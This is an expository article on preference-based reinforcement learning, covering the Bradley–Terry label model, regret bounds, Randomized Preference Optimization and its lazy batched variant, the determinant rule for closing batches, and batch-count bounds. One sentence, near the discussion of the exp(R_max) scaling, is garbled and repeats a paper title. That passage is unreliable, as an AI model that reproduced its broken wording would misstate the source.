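# Lazy updates and batched comparison queries in preference-based reinforcement learning

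## Learning from comparisons of trajectories, one label per round

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. For many tasks nobody can write down the reward, so preference-based reinforcement learning uses people's judgements instead. An annotator says which of two recordings of the agent's behaviour is better, and the agent infers a reward to pursue from many such answers. Developers of large language models use the same idea under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

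The standard algorithms in the theory of preference-based reinforcement learning request comparisons one at a time. Each answer changes the agent's estimate of the reward, which determines how the agent behaves next, and that behaviour supplies the next comparison. Suppose training needs 3,000 answers and each takes an annotator one minute. Labelling then takes fifty hours whether the team has one annotator or fifty, because only one can work at a time. If the algorithm didn't need each answer to choose the next comparison, fifty annotators could work in parallel and finish in one hour.

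### Trajectories and a linear reward

The agent acts in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. For example, an agent might push a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. The state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and the action is the push. A policy assigns to each state an action or probabilities over actions. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. Two runs of the same policy can give different trajectories because the next state, and sometimes the policy's choice of action, is random.

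The theory assumes that annotators judge by a hidden reward that is linear in known features. A vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ numbers describes each state and action (for the cart, perhaps whether the pole is upright and how much force the push used), and a hidden weight vector $\theta^*$ says how much each feature matters. One step then earns $\langle \theta^*, \phi(s,a) \rangle$, the weighted sum. Later steps count for less: the step at time $h$ carries a discount $\gamma^h$, with $\gamma$ below 1. The quantity $H_\gamma = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, and it equals 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Linearity lets a whole trajectory collapse into a single vector,

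$$\phi(\tau) = \sum_{h \ge 0} \gamma^h \phi(s_h, a_h),$$

and the trajectory's total discounted reward is $\langle \theta^*, \phi(\tau) \rangle$. The value of a policy $\pi$ under weights $\theta$, written $V^\pi_\theta$, is the average of this total over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces. It equals $\langle \theta, \phi(\pi) \rangle$, where $\phi(\pi)$ is the average trajectory vector.

### How much a label reveals

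A comparison query asks an annotator which of two trajectories is better, and the answer is a label. The usual assumption about labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in total reward into a probability:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\langle \theta^*, \phi(\tau_1) - \phi(\tau_2) \rangle\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose a cart trajectory has two features, its discounted time upright and its discounted force, with weights $\theta^* = (1, -0.5)$. Trajectory A has features $(4, 2)$ and a return of 3. Trajectory B stays upright just as long with twice the force, so it has features $(4, 4)$ and a return of 2. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so annotators prefer A to B about 73% of the time. They prefer B to a trajectory C with a return of 1 at the same rate. They prefer A to C about 88% of the time, because the two gaps add up to 2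 and $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$.

Disagreement among the answers is useful because, under the Bradley–Terry model, its rate reveals the size of the reward gap between two trajectories. An annotator who always picked the better trajectory would reveal only their order. Suppose three trajectories are worth 0, 1 and 10 under one reward function and 0, 9 and 10 under another. Noiseless labels are identical in the two cases. A policy that chooses the best or the worst trajectory with equal probability is worth 5 in both, while a policy that always produces the middle one is worth 1 in the first case and 9 in the second, so the labels can't determine which policy is better. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the first finite-time analysis of the general problem, showed that a unique optimal policy may not exist when preferences are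 deterministic.

The labels still identify rewards only up to a shift, because adding the same constant to every trajectory's total reward does not change the probability of any label. Xu and colleagues point out that methods such as Q-learning, which rely on observed reward values, therefore do not carry over directly.

The model also assumes that a single $\theta^*$ underlies every label, so the fifty annotators have the same preferences and their labels differ only by chance, which is a strong assumption for real people. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) relaxes it and gives upper and lower regret bounds for several sources whose total deviation from an ideal annotator stays within a budget. The algorithms described below still assume a single $\theta^*$.

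### Regret, suboptimality and query complexity

Learning proceeds in rounds. In round $t$ the agent runs two policies, $\pi_t$ and a comparator policy $\pi'_t$, and obtains one trajectory from each. Regret adds up the value lost over all $T$ rounds by running these policies instead of the best one, averaged over the two:

$$R(T) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( 2V^*_{\theta^*} - V^{\pi_t}_{\theta^*} - V^{\pi'_t}_{\theta^*} \right),$$

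where $V^*_{\theta^*}$ is the value of the best policy. The average is there because the agent really does run both: a comparator that crashes the cart costs as much as a new policy that does so. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, who study comparisons between single options instead of trajectories, likewise average over the two options they compare, though they measure the loss in probabilities of winning.

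Suboptimality is $V^*_{\theta^*} - V^{\hat\pi}_{\theta^*}$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy the algorithm outputs at the end. Query complexity is the number of labels the algorithm requests.

An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose the best policy has value 10, and an agent spends 1,000 rounds on policies chosen only because they are informative, with an average value of 4. Its regret is 6,000, but if it then outputs a policy with value 9.9, its suboptimality is 0.1. Another agent runs policies with an average value of 9.5 over the same number of rounds, so its regret is only 500. If it outputs the last policy it ran, and that policy has value 7, its suboptimality is 3. Low regret guarantees that the policies were good on average, but any single one may still be poor. The number of labels can also differ from the number of rounds. If the first agent ran 1,000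 pairs of trajectories and sent 150 of them to annotators, its regret counts all 1,000 rounds, but its query complexity is 150.

Regret is the natural measure when each run has consequences, as with a physical robot or a system already serving users. In a simulator, a failed run does no harm, so suboptimality is the better target. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* adopts that goal, combining an existing preference dataset with pure exploration online. Wu and Sun (2024), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, treat efficiency in samples, labels and computing time as separate requirements. None of these measures includes time spent waiting for annotators. An algorithm that collects 3,000 labels one after another and one that collects them in ten large batches can score the same on regret, suboptimality and query complexity.

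### Estimating the reward and how far to trust the estimate

After some rounds the agent holds a list of comparisons. For the $k$-th pair it stores the difference $x_k = \phi(\tau_k) - \phi(\tau'_k)$ and the label $y_k$, which is 1 if the annotator preferred $\tau_k$ and 0 otherwise. Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the weights under which the labels received would have been most probable. That means minimising

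$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_k \big[\, y_k \log \sigma(\langle \theta, x_k \rangle) + (1-y_k) \log \sigma(-\langle \theta, x_k \rangle) \,\big]$$

over all $\theta$ of length at most some bound $B$. This is logistic regression, a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. Call the result in round $t$ $\hat\theta_t$.

An estimate from a few labels can be far off, and it can be far off in some directions and accurate in others. The design matrix keeps track of this:

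$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} x_k x_k^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ a small positive constant. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda = 1$, and ten comparisons so far, in each of which the trajectories differed by 1 in time upright and not at all in force. Then $V$ is diagonal with entries 11 and 1. The agent has tested the first weight repeatedly and knows nothing from experience about the second. For a direction $x$, the number $\|x\|_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top V^{-1} x}$ measures how untested it is: about 0.30 for time upright, and 1 for force.

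The determinant of $V$ summarizes the comparisons so far in one number, here 11. An eleventh comparison of the same kind would raise it to 12, while a comparison between trajectories that differ by 1 in force alone would raise it to 22. The labels $y_k$ do not appear in $V_t$, so the agent can calculate how informative a comparison is, by this measure, before anyone labels it.

The estimate and the design matrix together define a confidence ellipsoid, a region around $\hat\theta_t$ that contains the true weights with high probability:

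$$\mathcal{E}_t = \left\{ \theta : (\theta - \hat\theta_t)^\top V_t\, (\theta - \hat\theta_t) \le \beta_t^2 \right\}.$$

In the example, the ellipsoid extends $0.30\,\beta_t$ to either side of the estimate along the well-tested axis and $\beta_t$ along the other. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) shows that a radius $\beta_t$ with $\beta_t^2$ of order $\kappa\,[\log(1/\delta) + d \log(t/d)] + \lambda$ is large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$ in all rounds simultaneously.

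The constant $\kappa$ is specific to learning from comparisons. It is the largest value of $1/\sigma'(z)$ over all reward gaps $z$ the problem allows, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$ and $1/\sigma'(z) = e^z + 2 + e^{-z}$. This expression is about 4 when two options have nearly equal rewards. If utilities range from −5 to 5, gaps can reach 10, and Kayal and colleagues calculate that $\kappa$ then exceeds 22,028. In a long task, even small rewards can produce gaps this large. With an effective horizon of 100, for example, per-step rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 allow totals from −5 to 5.

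The reason is that the curve is flat at its ends, so when one trajectory is almost certain to win, the labels give little information about how much better it is. At a gap of 8 the worse trajectory wins about once in 3,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 10 about once in 22,000. Telling these gaps apart takes thousands of labels, nearly all of them identical. A few dozen labels are enough to tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 2, because the win probability rises from 50 per cent to 88 per cent.

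Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that this is a real weakness of many algorithms and no artefact of loose proofs. If the comparator is a fixed, mediocre policy, each new policy beats it almost every time, good or merely decent, and the labels stop guiding improvement. They replace the comparator at intervals with a better one and reward the agent for exploring in terms of the probability of winning, and the number of samples their algorithm needs then grows polynomially with the reward range instead of exponentially. Kayal and colleagues remove $\kappa$ from their regret bound by discarding weak options as they go, so that close contenders increasingly face each other; their setting has no trajectories and no policies to plan. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,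 a paper from 2026, *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)

 likewise measures performance by preference regret, the shortfall in the probability of winning, which is how a recent line of work avoids the exponential dependence.

### Randomized Preference Optimization

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues build their one-label-per-round algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), from these parts and an RL oracle. The oracle is a subroutine that takes any weight vector $\theta$ and, with high probability, returns a policy whose value under $\theta$ is within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. In practice, an ordinary reinforcement learning method such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) serves as the oracle. Each round of RPO runs as follows.

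1. The algorithm takes the current estimate $\hat\theta_t$, fitted to all labels so far, and the design matrix $V_t$.
2. It draws a random weight vector $\tilde\theta_t$ from a Gaussian distribution with centre $\hat\theta_t$ and covariance $\beta_t^2 V_t^{-1}$.
3. It passes $\tilde\theta_t$ to the RL oracle, which returns the new policy $\pi_t$.
4. It runs $\pi_t$ once and the previous round's policy $\pi_{t-1}$ once, which gives a pair of trajectories.
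5. It asks an annotator which trajectory is better, waits for the label, adds the comparison to its data and fits the estimate again.

The random draw in step 2 makes the agent explore. In the cart example, the drawn weight on time upright stays close to its estimate, while the drawn weight on force has a standard deviation over three times as large. Some rounds therefore produce a policy that avoids force and others a policy that uses it freely, and comparing successive policies tests the weight on force, which earlier comparisons left more uncertain. As comparisons accumulate, the Gaussian narrows and the policies change less from round to round.

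Many earlier algorithms explore by optimism instead. They look for the policy that maximises its estimated value plus a bonus for being informative,

$$V^{\pi}_{\hat\theta_t} + \beta_t \,\| \phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi'_t) \|_{V_t^{-1}}.$$

The statistical guarantees are good, but the maximisation is intractable. The estimated value is a sum of rewards over steps, which reinforcement learning methods can handle. The bonus is a norm of the policy's average features, which does not split into rewards for individual steps. It is a convex function of how often the policy visits each state and action, and maximising a convex function is NP-hard in general. The maximum is at a corner of the set of possible visiting frequencies, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. With twenty states and four actions in each, there are about a trillion such policies. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite earlier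 work showing that the problem remains hard even when the states are finite and the agent knows exactly how its environment behaves.

A sampled $\tilde\theta_t$ avoids the problem because it defines a linear reward, which the oracle can plan for. The proof then requires the sample to be optimistic often enough. The advantage of the best policy under $\theta$ over the comparator is a convex function of $\theta$, so its maximum over the confidence ellipsoid lies on the boundary. The Gaussian sample is at least as favourable as this maximum with probability at least $1/(4\sqrt{e\pi})$, about 8.5 per cent. Because this minimum probability is the same in every round, the proof can bound the losses from pessimistic rounds in terms of the uncertainty that exploration steadily reduces.

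The resulting theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(T) \le c\,\big(\log(dT/\delta)\big)^{3/2}\,\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$$

for some constant $c$.

Up to small terms, the loss in a round is at most the radius of the region from which the algorithm draws its weights, times $\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, which measures how untested the new comparison is. The confidence ellipsoid contributes $\sqrt{\kappa d}$ to the radius, and a Gaussian draw in $d$ dimensions typically increases it by another factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Each comparison multiplies the determinant of the design matrix by exactly $1 + \|x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}$, but $T$ comparisons of bounded length can raise the determinant only to the order of $T^d$. The agent therefore cannot keep meeting untested directions. The squares $\|x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}$ sum to at most the order of $d \log T$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the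 unsquared terms sum to at most the order of $\sqrt{dT\log T}$. Ignoring the logarithm, multiplying $\sqrt{\kappa d}$, $\sqrt{d}$ and $\sqrt{dT}$ gives $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$.

Quadrupling the number of rounds thus doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per round. The extra $\sqrt{d}$ comes from sampling at random. The factor $\sqrt{\kappa}$ is more worrying, since raising $\kappa$ from 4 to 22,028 makes the bound about 74 times as large. Comparing each policy with its predecessor should help in practice, because both improve together and their trajectories come to have similar rewards, but the bound uses the largest reward gap that the problem permits.

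A variant of RPO is designed for settings where only the final policy matters. It centres the Gaussian at zero instead of at $\hat\theta_t$, so it explores without trying to perform well. After the last round, it averages its estimates from all rounds and uses the oracle to compute a policy for that average. The suboptimality of this policy is of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 / T}$, up to logarithms, but regret during learning may grow linearly in $T$. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm could achieve both guarantees.

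They also name three practical limits of RPO. It calls the RL oracle in every round, and where states are continuous each call can be a long training run. It also needs a label in every round, so one human annotator must stay available throughout while any others have nothing to do. The label affects the next round only through $\hat\theta_{t+1}$, the centre of the Gaussian, because the design matrix and the radius $\beta_t$ can be computed without labels. An algorithm that could tolerate a slightly outdated centre would not have to wait for each label, and their lazy variant exploits this.

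The last limit is that RPO sends every pair for labelling, even when its label would add little information. In the cart example, an eleventh comparison of time upright takes an annotator the same minute as a first comparison of force, but it raises the determinant by 9 per cent, while the force comparison would double it.

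## How a batch is collected and when it closes

Lazy Randomized Preference Optimization (LRPO) is the version of RPO that doesn't wait for each label. It runs many rounds on the same reward estimate, stores the trajectory pairs, and sends them to annotators in one batch when the pairs together contain enough new information. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues include a step that selects which stored pairs to label, but they also run experiments without it. The version described here omits that step, so annotators label every pair.

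### The loop

LRPO keeps two matrices, both of which start as $\lambda I$. The design matrix $V$ covers only labelled comparisons, while $W$ covers all comparisons so far, including the unlabelled ones in the current batch. The index $s$ is the round in which the current batch began, so $s = 1$ at the start, and $C$ is a positive constant that the user chooses. Round $t$ runs as follows.

1. The algorithm checks whether $\det W_t > (1+C)\det W_s$. If so, the batch closes and steps 2 to 4 follow. If not, the algorithm goes straight to step 5.
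2. It sends every stored pair to the annotators, who can work at the same time, and waits until all the labels are in.
3. It adds the labelled comparisons to its data, sets $V_t$ equal to $W_t$, and fits a new estimate $\hat\theta_t$ to all labels so far.
4. It calls the RL oracle on $\hat\theta_t$. The policy that comes back is the comparator policy $\pi'$ for the next batch. The algorithm then empties the store and sets $s = t$.
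5. It draws a weight vector $\tilde\theta_t$ from a Gaussian distribution with centre $\hat\theta_s$ and covariance $\beta_s^2 V_s^{-1}$.
6. It calls the RL oracle on $\tilde\theta_t$, which gives the new policy $\pi_t$.
7. It runs $\pi_t$ once and $\pi'$ once, and computes the feature difference $x_t$ of the two trajectories.
8. It adds $x_t x_t^\top$ to $W_t$ and stores the pair.

The reward estimate, the Gaussian around it and the comparator policy stay fixed until the batch closes. RPO instead compares each policy with the one from the previous round. The regret proof uses the fixed comparator. Under the fixed estimate, no policy beats the comparator by more than the oracle's error $\varepsilon$, so the comparator can be much worse than $\pi_t$ only if the estimate is wrong.

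No labels exist before the first batch, so its estimate is an arbitrary starting value. The pseudocode doesn't name a comparator for this batch, but one extra oracle call on the starting value would supply the kind the proof needs.

The Gaussian should keep the width set by $V_s$ throughout the batch, even though the algorithm could use $W_t$ to narrow it without waiting for labels. The ellipsoid around $\hat\theta_s$ is likely to contain $\theta^*$ because the agent fitted $\hat\theta_s$ to the labelled comparisons in $V_s$. The agent did not use the newer pairs in $W_t$ for that fit, so they can't make $\hat\theta_s$ more accurate.

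The acting policy, by contrast, changes in every round, because LRPO draws a new weight vector each time and plans for it. Over $T$ rounds, LRPO calls the RL oracle $T$ times for the acting policies and once more per closed batch for the comparator, which is slightly more often than RPO does. The lazy version therefore reduces the waiting for annotators but not the computation.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues list these calls as an open limitation. In theory, a reward-free method would make them sample-efficient, because it explores the environment once without any reward and can then compute a good policy for any reward. But PPO and similar methods are not reward-free and often need many samples for each new reward. It is not known whether fewer calls would suffice or whether reward-free oracles can work in practice.

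Keeping one draw for a whole batch would remove most of the calls. But the guarantee for RPO relies on each round's new draw having at least an 8.5 per cent chance of being optimistic. With one draw per batch, a single pessimistic draw could stay in use for thousands of rounds.

All draws within a batch come from the same Gaussian, and the batch's trajectories don't affect the agent's behavior until the batch ends. In principle, a team with many computers could therefore train the batch's policies in parallel, run them, and discard the surplus once it finds where the batch closes.

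### The determinant rule

Step 1 is the determinant rule. Each comparison multiplies the determinant of $W_t$ by $1 + \|x_t\|^2_{W_t^{-1}}$, so the agent can keep a running product of these factors and close the batch once it exceeds $1 + C$.

In the cart example, ten labelled comparisons of time upright have brought the determinant to 11. With $C = 1$, the next batch closes when the determinant exceeds 22. If the new pairs differ by 1 in time upright alone, each adds 1 to the determinant and the batch closes after twelve pairs. If they differ by 1 in force alone, each adds 11 and the batch closes after two. The agent therefore returns to the annotators after fewer pairs when those pairs differ in ways that earlier comparisons didn't cover.

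The determinant has a geometric meaning. The confidence ellipsoid has one half-axis for each eigenvalue $v_i$ of the design matrix, with length $\beta/\sqrt{v_i}$. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so

$$\text{volume of the ellipsoid} \;\propto\; \frac{\beta^d}{\sqrt{\det V}}.$$

Ignoring the slow growth of $\beta$, doubling the determinant divides the volume of the agent's uncertainty by $\sqrt 2$, a reduction of 29 per cent. With $C = 1$, a batch therefore closes as soon as its labels would shrink this volume by more than 29 per cent. With $C = 3$, the threshold is 50 per cent.

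A 29 per cent reduction in volume is a modest gain when there are many dimensions. If the reduction is spread evenly over ten directions, each half-axis gets only 3.4 per cent shorter, so problems with many features need many batches.

The rule for closing a batch depends only on trajectory features, so the agent can tell that a batch is complete before annotators have seen any of its pairs. Labeling can therefore wait until the batch closes. A more obvious rule, closing the batch once the reward estimate has moved far enough, would require labels while the batch was still being collected.

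The agent can't know in advance when a batch will close, because that depends on which trajectories it happens to produce. The confidence guarantee from the previous section covers all rounds simultaneously, so it holds whenever a batch closes, whereas a guarantee for one fixed round would be of little use here.

The determinant rule doesn't use labels, so it doesn't account for how predictable they are. Suppose the true weights on time upright and force are $(1, -0.5)$, as before, and the agent has no data yet. A pair with feature difference $(4, 8)$ has a reward gap of 0, so either label is equally likely. A pair with feature difference $(8, -4)$ has a gap of 10, so its label is almost certain in advance. The two differences are equally long, so with $\lambda = 1$ each pair multiplies the determinant by 81. The rule therefore rates the pairs as equally informative, although the agent will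 almost certainly learn nothing about the size of the gap from the second label.

A finer measure would weight each comparison by the slope of the curve $\sigma$ at its reward gap, which amounts to using the second derivative of the logistic loss. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues chose the unweighted $V$ because the agent can update it and its inverse with little computation after each comparison. They add that weighting would remove $\sqrt\kappa$ from the confidence set, but the factor would reappear in the regret bound. Their analysis uses the constant $\kappa$ to account for the whole difference between how much a pair changes the determinant and how much information its label provides.

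### A rule invented to save computation

*Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) introduced the rule for linear bandits, long before it was used for labels. In these problems, an agent repeatedly picks a vector from a set and immediately receives a noisy reward whose mean is linear in that vector. The paper's algorithm, OFUL, is optimistic. At every step, it searches for the action and the weight vector in the confidence ellipsoid that together give the highest predicted reward. Because this search takes a lot of computation, the rarely switching version of OFUL repeats it only when the determinant has grown by a factor of $1 + C$ since the last search. In between, it chooses actions using the weight vector from that search.

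On a two-dimensional test problem with 10,000 steps, the rarely switching version had similar regret to the original and used about 1/350 of the computation. The test involved no annotators, and the reward still arrived after every step.

The rule was invented to reduce planning. The rarely switching algorithm of 2011 holds its optimistic weight vector fixed so that it plans less often, though it receives feedback as often as before. LRPO uses the same rule to hold its estimate fixed, which lets feedback arrive in batches. It still plans as often as before, which Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave as an open limitation.

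Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing their rule with the "doubling trick", which is for algorithms that don't know how long they will run. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020) still calls it a determinant-based doubling trick, and puts the number of policy switches for OFUL at order $d \log T$. It adds that some other bandit algorithms maintain about $\log T$ information matrices instead of one, and that applying the rule naively to them leads to order $d \log^2 T$ switches. LRPO applies the rule to a single matrix, so its number of switches stays at order $d \log T$.

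Bandit algorithms still use this rule. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) combines OFUL with episodes that end when the determinant has doubled, to limit how often the agent switches from one repeated action to another. In *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, Yu and Oh (2026) treat rare switching as a separate type of schedule from those with fixed update times and those whose interval lengths are chosen along the way. They also explain the principle behind it, which is that even when learning from rewards is slow and resource-intensive, an agent can easily update statistics that need no feedback, such as the matrix of past feature vectors, because it has already observed everything that goes into them.

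### How many batches there can be

The number of batches is bounded because the determinant must grow by a constant factor before each batch closes, and $T$ comparisons with feature differences of bounded length can increase it only by a limited amount. Let $N$ be the number of batches that close within $T$ rounds, $d$ the number of features, $X$ the maximum length of a feature difference $x_t$, and $W$ the matrix after $T$ rounds.

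The determinant starts at $\det(\lambda I) = \lambda^d$, and every closing means that it has grown by a factor of more than $1 + C$ since the last one. After $N$ closings,

$$\det W \ge (1+C)^N \lambda^d.$$

For the limit from above, let $w_1, \dots, w_d$ be the eigenvalues of $W$, which are all positive. Their product is the determinant and their sum is the trace. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so

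$$\det W \le \left( \frac{\operatorname{tr} W}{d} \right)^d.$$

This is the trace–determinant inequality, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove it in the same way. The trace is easy to bound. The starting matrix $\lambda I$ has trace $\lambda d$, and each comparison adds $\|x_t\|^2$, which is at most $X^2$. Hence $\operatorname{tr} W \le \lambda d + T X^2$. Putting the two limits together gives

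$$(1+C)^N \lambda^d \le \left( \lambda + \frac{T X^2}{d} \right)^d,$$

and dividing by $\lambda^d$ and taking logarithms gives

$$N \le \frac{d}{\log(1+C)} \, \log\left( 1 + \frac{T X^2}{\lambda d} \right).$$

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* states this bound with $L H_\gamma$ in place of $X$, where $L$ is the greatest length of the features $\phi(s,a)$ of a single step and $H_\gamma$ is the effective horizon:

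$$N \le \frac{d}{\log(1+C)} \, \log\left( 1 + \frac{T (L H_\gamma)^2}{\lambda d} \right).$$

The difference between two trajectory feature vectors can be as long as $2 L H_\gamma$, because each vector has length at most $L H_\gamma$ and the two can point in opposite directions. The safe value is therefore $X = 2 L H_\gamma$, which the paper uses elsewhere in its appendix. Mistakenly using $X = L H_\gamma$ changes the bound on the number of batches only slightly, because $X$ appears inside a logarithm. Correcting the error adds at most $d \log 4 / \log(1+C)$ batches, or $2d$ when $C = 1$. With ten features, $L = 1$, an effective horizon of 100, 10,000 rounds and $\lambda = C = 1$, the bound rises from 232 batches to 252.

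The number of rounds $T$ also appears inside the logarithm, so with ten features and $C = 1$, a run ten times as long needs at most about 33 more batches. The average batch therefore grows with the length of the run, and its size is of order $T/(d \log T)$. But the number of features $d$ multiplies the logarithm, so doubling it nearly doubles the number of batches.

The user chooses the constant $C$. As $C$ approaches zero, every pair that differs at all closes a batch, and the algorithm returns to collecting one label at a time. Squaring $1 + C$ halves the bound on the number of batches, so raising $C$ from 1 to 3 halves it, and raising $C$ to 15 halves it again. A larger $C$ also increases the regret bound, which is multiplied by $\sqrt{1+C}$.

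### Small batches first, large ones later

As an illustration, suppose there is a single feature, every pair of trajectories differs by exactly 1 in it, and $\lambda = C = 1$. Then $W$ is just a number, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 per round. The first batch closes when $W$ exceeds 2, which happens after two pairs, with $W$ at 3. The second closes when $W$ exceeds 6, after four more pairs. Over 10,000 rounds the batches look like this:

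| Batch | Pairs | Rounds | $W$ at the start of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1–2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3–6 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 7–14 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 15–30 | 15 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 12 | 4,096 | 4,095–8,190 | 4,095 |
| 13 | 1,810 (unfinished) | 8,191–10,000 | 8,191 |

Each full batch holds two more pairs than all earlier batches combined. The run uses 13 batches, which is the formula's limit. The agent stops to wait for labels 12 times, because the 13th batch is still open when the run ends and its labels would come too late to change any policy.

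Real problems have more than one feature, which raises the bound on the number of batches. With ten features and the other numbers unchanged (10,000 rounds, feature differences of length 1, and $\lambda = 1$), the bound is 99 batches for $C = 1$, 49 for $C = 3$ and 30 for $C = 9$. A run that reached the bound would average about 100, 200 and 330 pairs per batch, respectively.

The batches also grow much more slowly than with a single feature. If the comparisons test the ten directions evenly, after $n$ pairs each eigenvalue is about $1 + n/10$, and the determinant is that number to the tenth power. The determinant doubles when each eigenvalue grows by a factor of $2^{1/10}$, or about 1.07. With $C = 1$, each batch is therefore about 7 per cent larger than the one before, whereas with a single feature it was twice as large.

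Lazy updating offers little parallel work early in a run and much more later. If the pairs test the ten directions strictly in turn, the first ten batches hold two pairs each. Only two people on a team of fifty annotators would have work at a time, and the agent would stop for labels after every second round. A batch that closes near round 10,000 holds about 670 pairs, enough to keep all fifty busy. Batches also close more often early in the run. The bound on the number of batches is 49 after 306 rounds, and the remaining 9,694 rounds add only 50 more.

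The user can enlarge the early batches by choosing a larger $\lambda$, which makes the determinant start higher and take more comparisons to double. With $\lambda = 100$, the bound for $C = 1$ drops from 99 batches to 34. But a larger $\lambda$ also widens the confidence ellipsoid, because $\beta^2$ contains a term $4\lambda B^2$, where $B$ is the assumed maximum length of the weight vector.

Labels collected before the run have the same effect without widening the ellipsoid in this way. If the agent begins with 1,000 labelled pairs that cover the ten directions evenly, each eigenvalue starts at 101. The first batch then holds about 73 pairs instead of two, and the next 10,000 rounds need at most 34 batches.

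## Delayed labels, delayed parameters and delayed policies

LRPO trains a new policy every round but holds its reward estimate fixed for a whole batch. Another algorithm might use each label as it arrives, yet keep the same policy for a thousand rounds. Both adapt less than an ordinary online learner, but only LRPO lets fifty annotators work in parallel. Yu and Oh point out that the bandit literature uses "batched" in several senses that differ in practice.

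Most of the definitions come from contextual bandits, which are bandit problems in which the set of options, called the context, can change every round. In preference learning, labels replace rewards, and the trajectories already run replace contexts and past actions.

### Four restrictions

Batched feedback restricts when labels arrive. In Yu and Oh's definition, the $T$ rounds are divided into $B$ intervals, and the learner receives an interval's feedback only when the interval ends. The learner may still change its policy in every round of an interval if it can do so without the missing labels. When $B = T$, each interval is one round long, so the learner receives one label per round.

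Rare parameter updates instead restrict the learner, which may revise its label-based estimate at most $B$ times in $T$ rounds, even if labels arrive more often. Yu and Oh have in mind systems where each revision takes a lot of work because it requires privacy checks, human validation or joining logs. Between revisions, the learner may still process unlabelled data and act on it. Their algorithm BLCE, for example, updates its matrix of past feature vectors after every choice and, for part of each interval, chooses the options that are most uncertain under that matrix. In the cart example, a learner like this would switch to force after ten comparisons of time upright, before seeing any of the ten labels.

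Rare policy switches limit how often the acting policy changes. Wang, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation under Adaptivity Constraints*, count a switch whenever the policy for one of the $K$ runs differs from the policy for the run before it:

$$N = \#\{\, k : 2 \le k \le K,\ \pi_k \neq \pi_{k-1} \,\}.$$

*Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) defines the global switching cost as the number of times the policy changes, where a different action in even one state at one step counts as a change. Its local switching cost counts the combinations of state and step at which the action changes, which suits cases where larger changes cost more to deploy. The local count can be infinite when states are continuous, as in the cart task.

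A policy switch also differs from a policy update inside the computer. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, describes low-adaptive learning as a setting where the learner switches the data-collecting policy only a few times but makes several updates on the collected data. One reason to limit switches is that a new policy may need a safety check before anyone runs it.

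A strictly batched learner must fix its policy at the start of each batch. The policy may be randomized and may depend on the current context, but not on anything that happened earlier in the batch. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design*, by Ruan, Yang and Zhou, uses the term "batch learning" to mean that batch lengths are set in advance, the learner follows one possibly randomized policy throughout each batch, and rewards arrive only at the end of the batch. Wang and colleagues apply the same restrictions to reinforcement learning.

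Whether strict batching is reasonable depends on why the learner works in batches. Zhang, Ji and Zhou (2022), in *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits*, distinguish two situations. In one, deploying a policy is expensive and the team can't monitor it in real time, as with a fleet of autonomous vehicles, so no data comes back until the batch ends. In the other, only the rewards are late, as in clinical trials and crowdsourcing, and the learner may look at the contexts of the coming batch before it fixes its policy.

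Comparing trajectories is like crowdsourcing in that only the labels are delayed. The agent has each trajectory as soon as it runs the policy. But unlike the records of patients recruited for a trial, the trajectories don't exist before the batch starts, so the agent can react to them only as it collects them.

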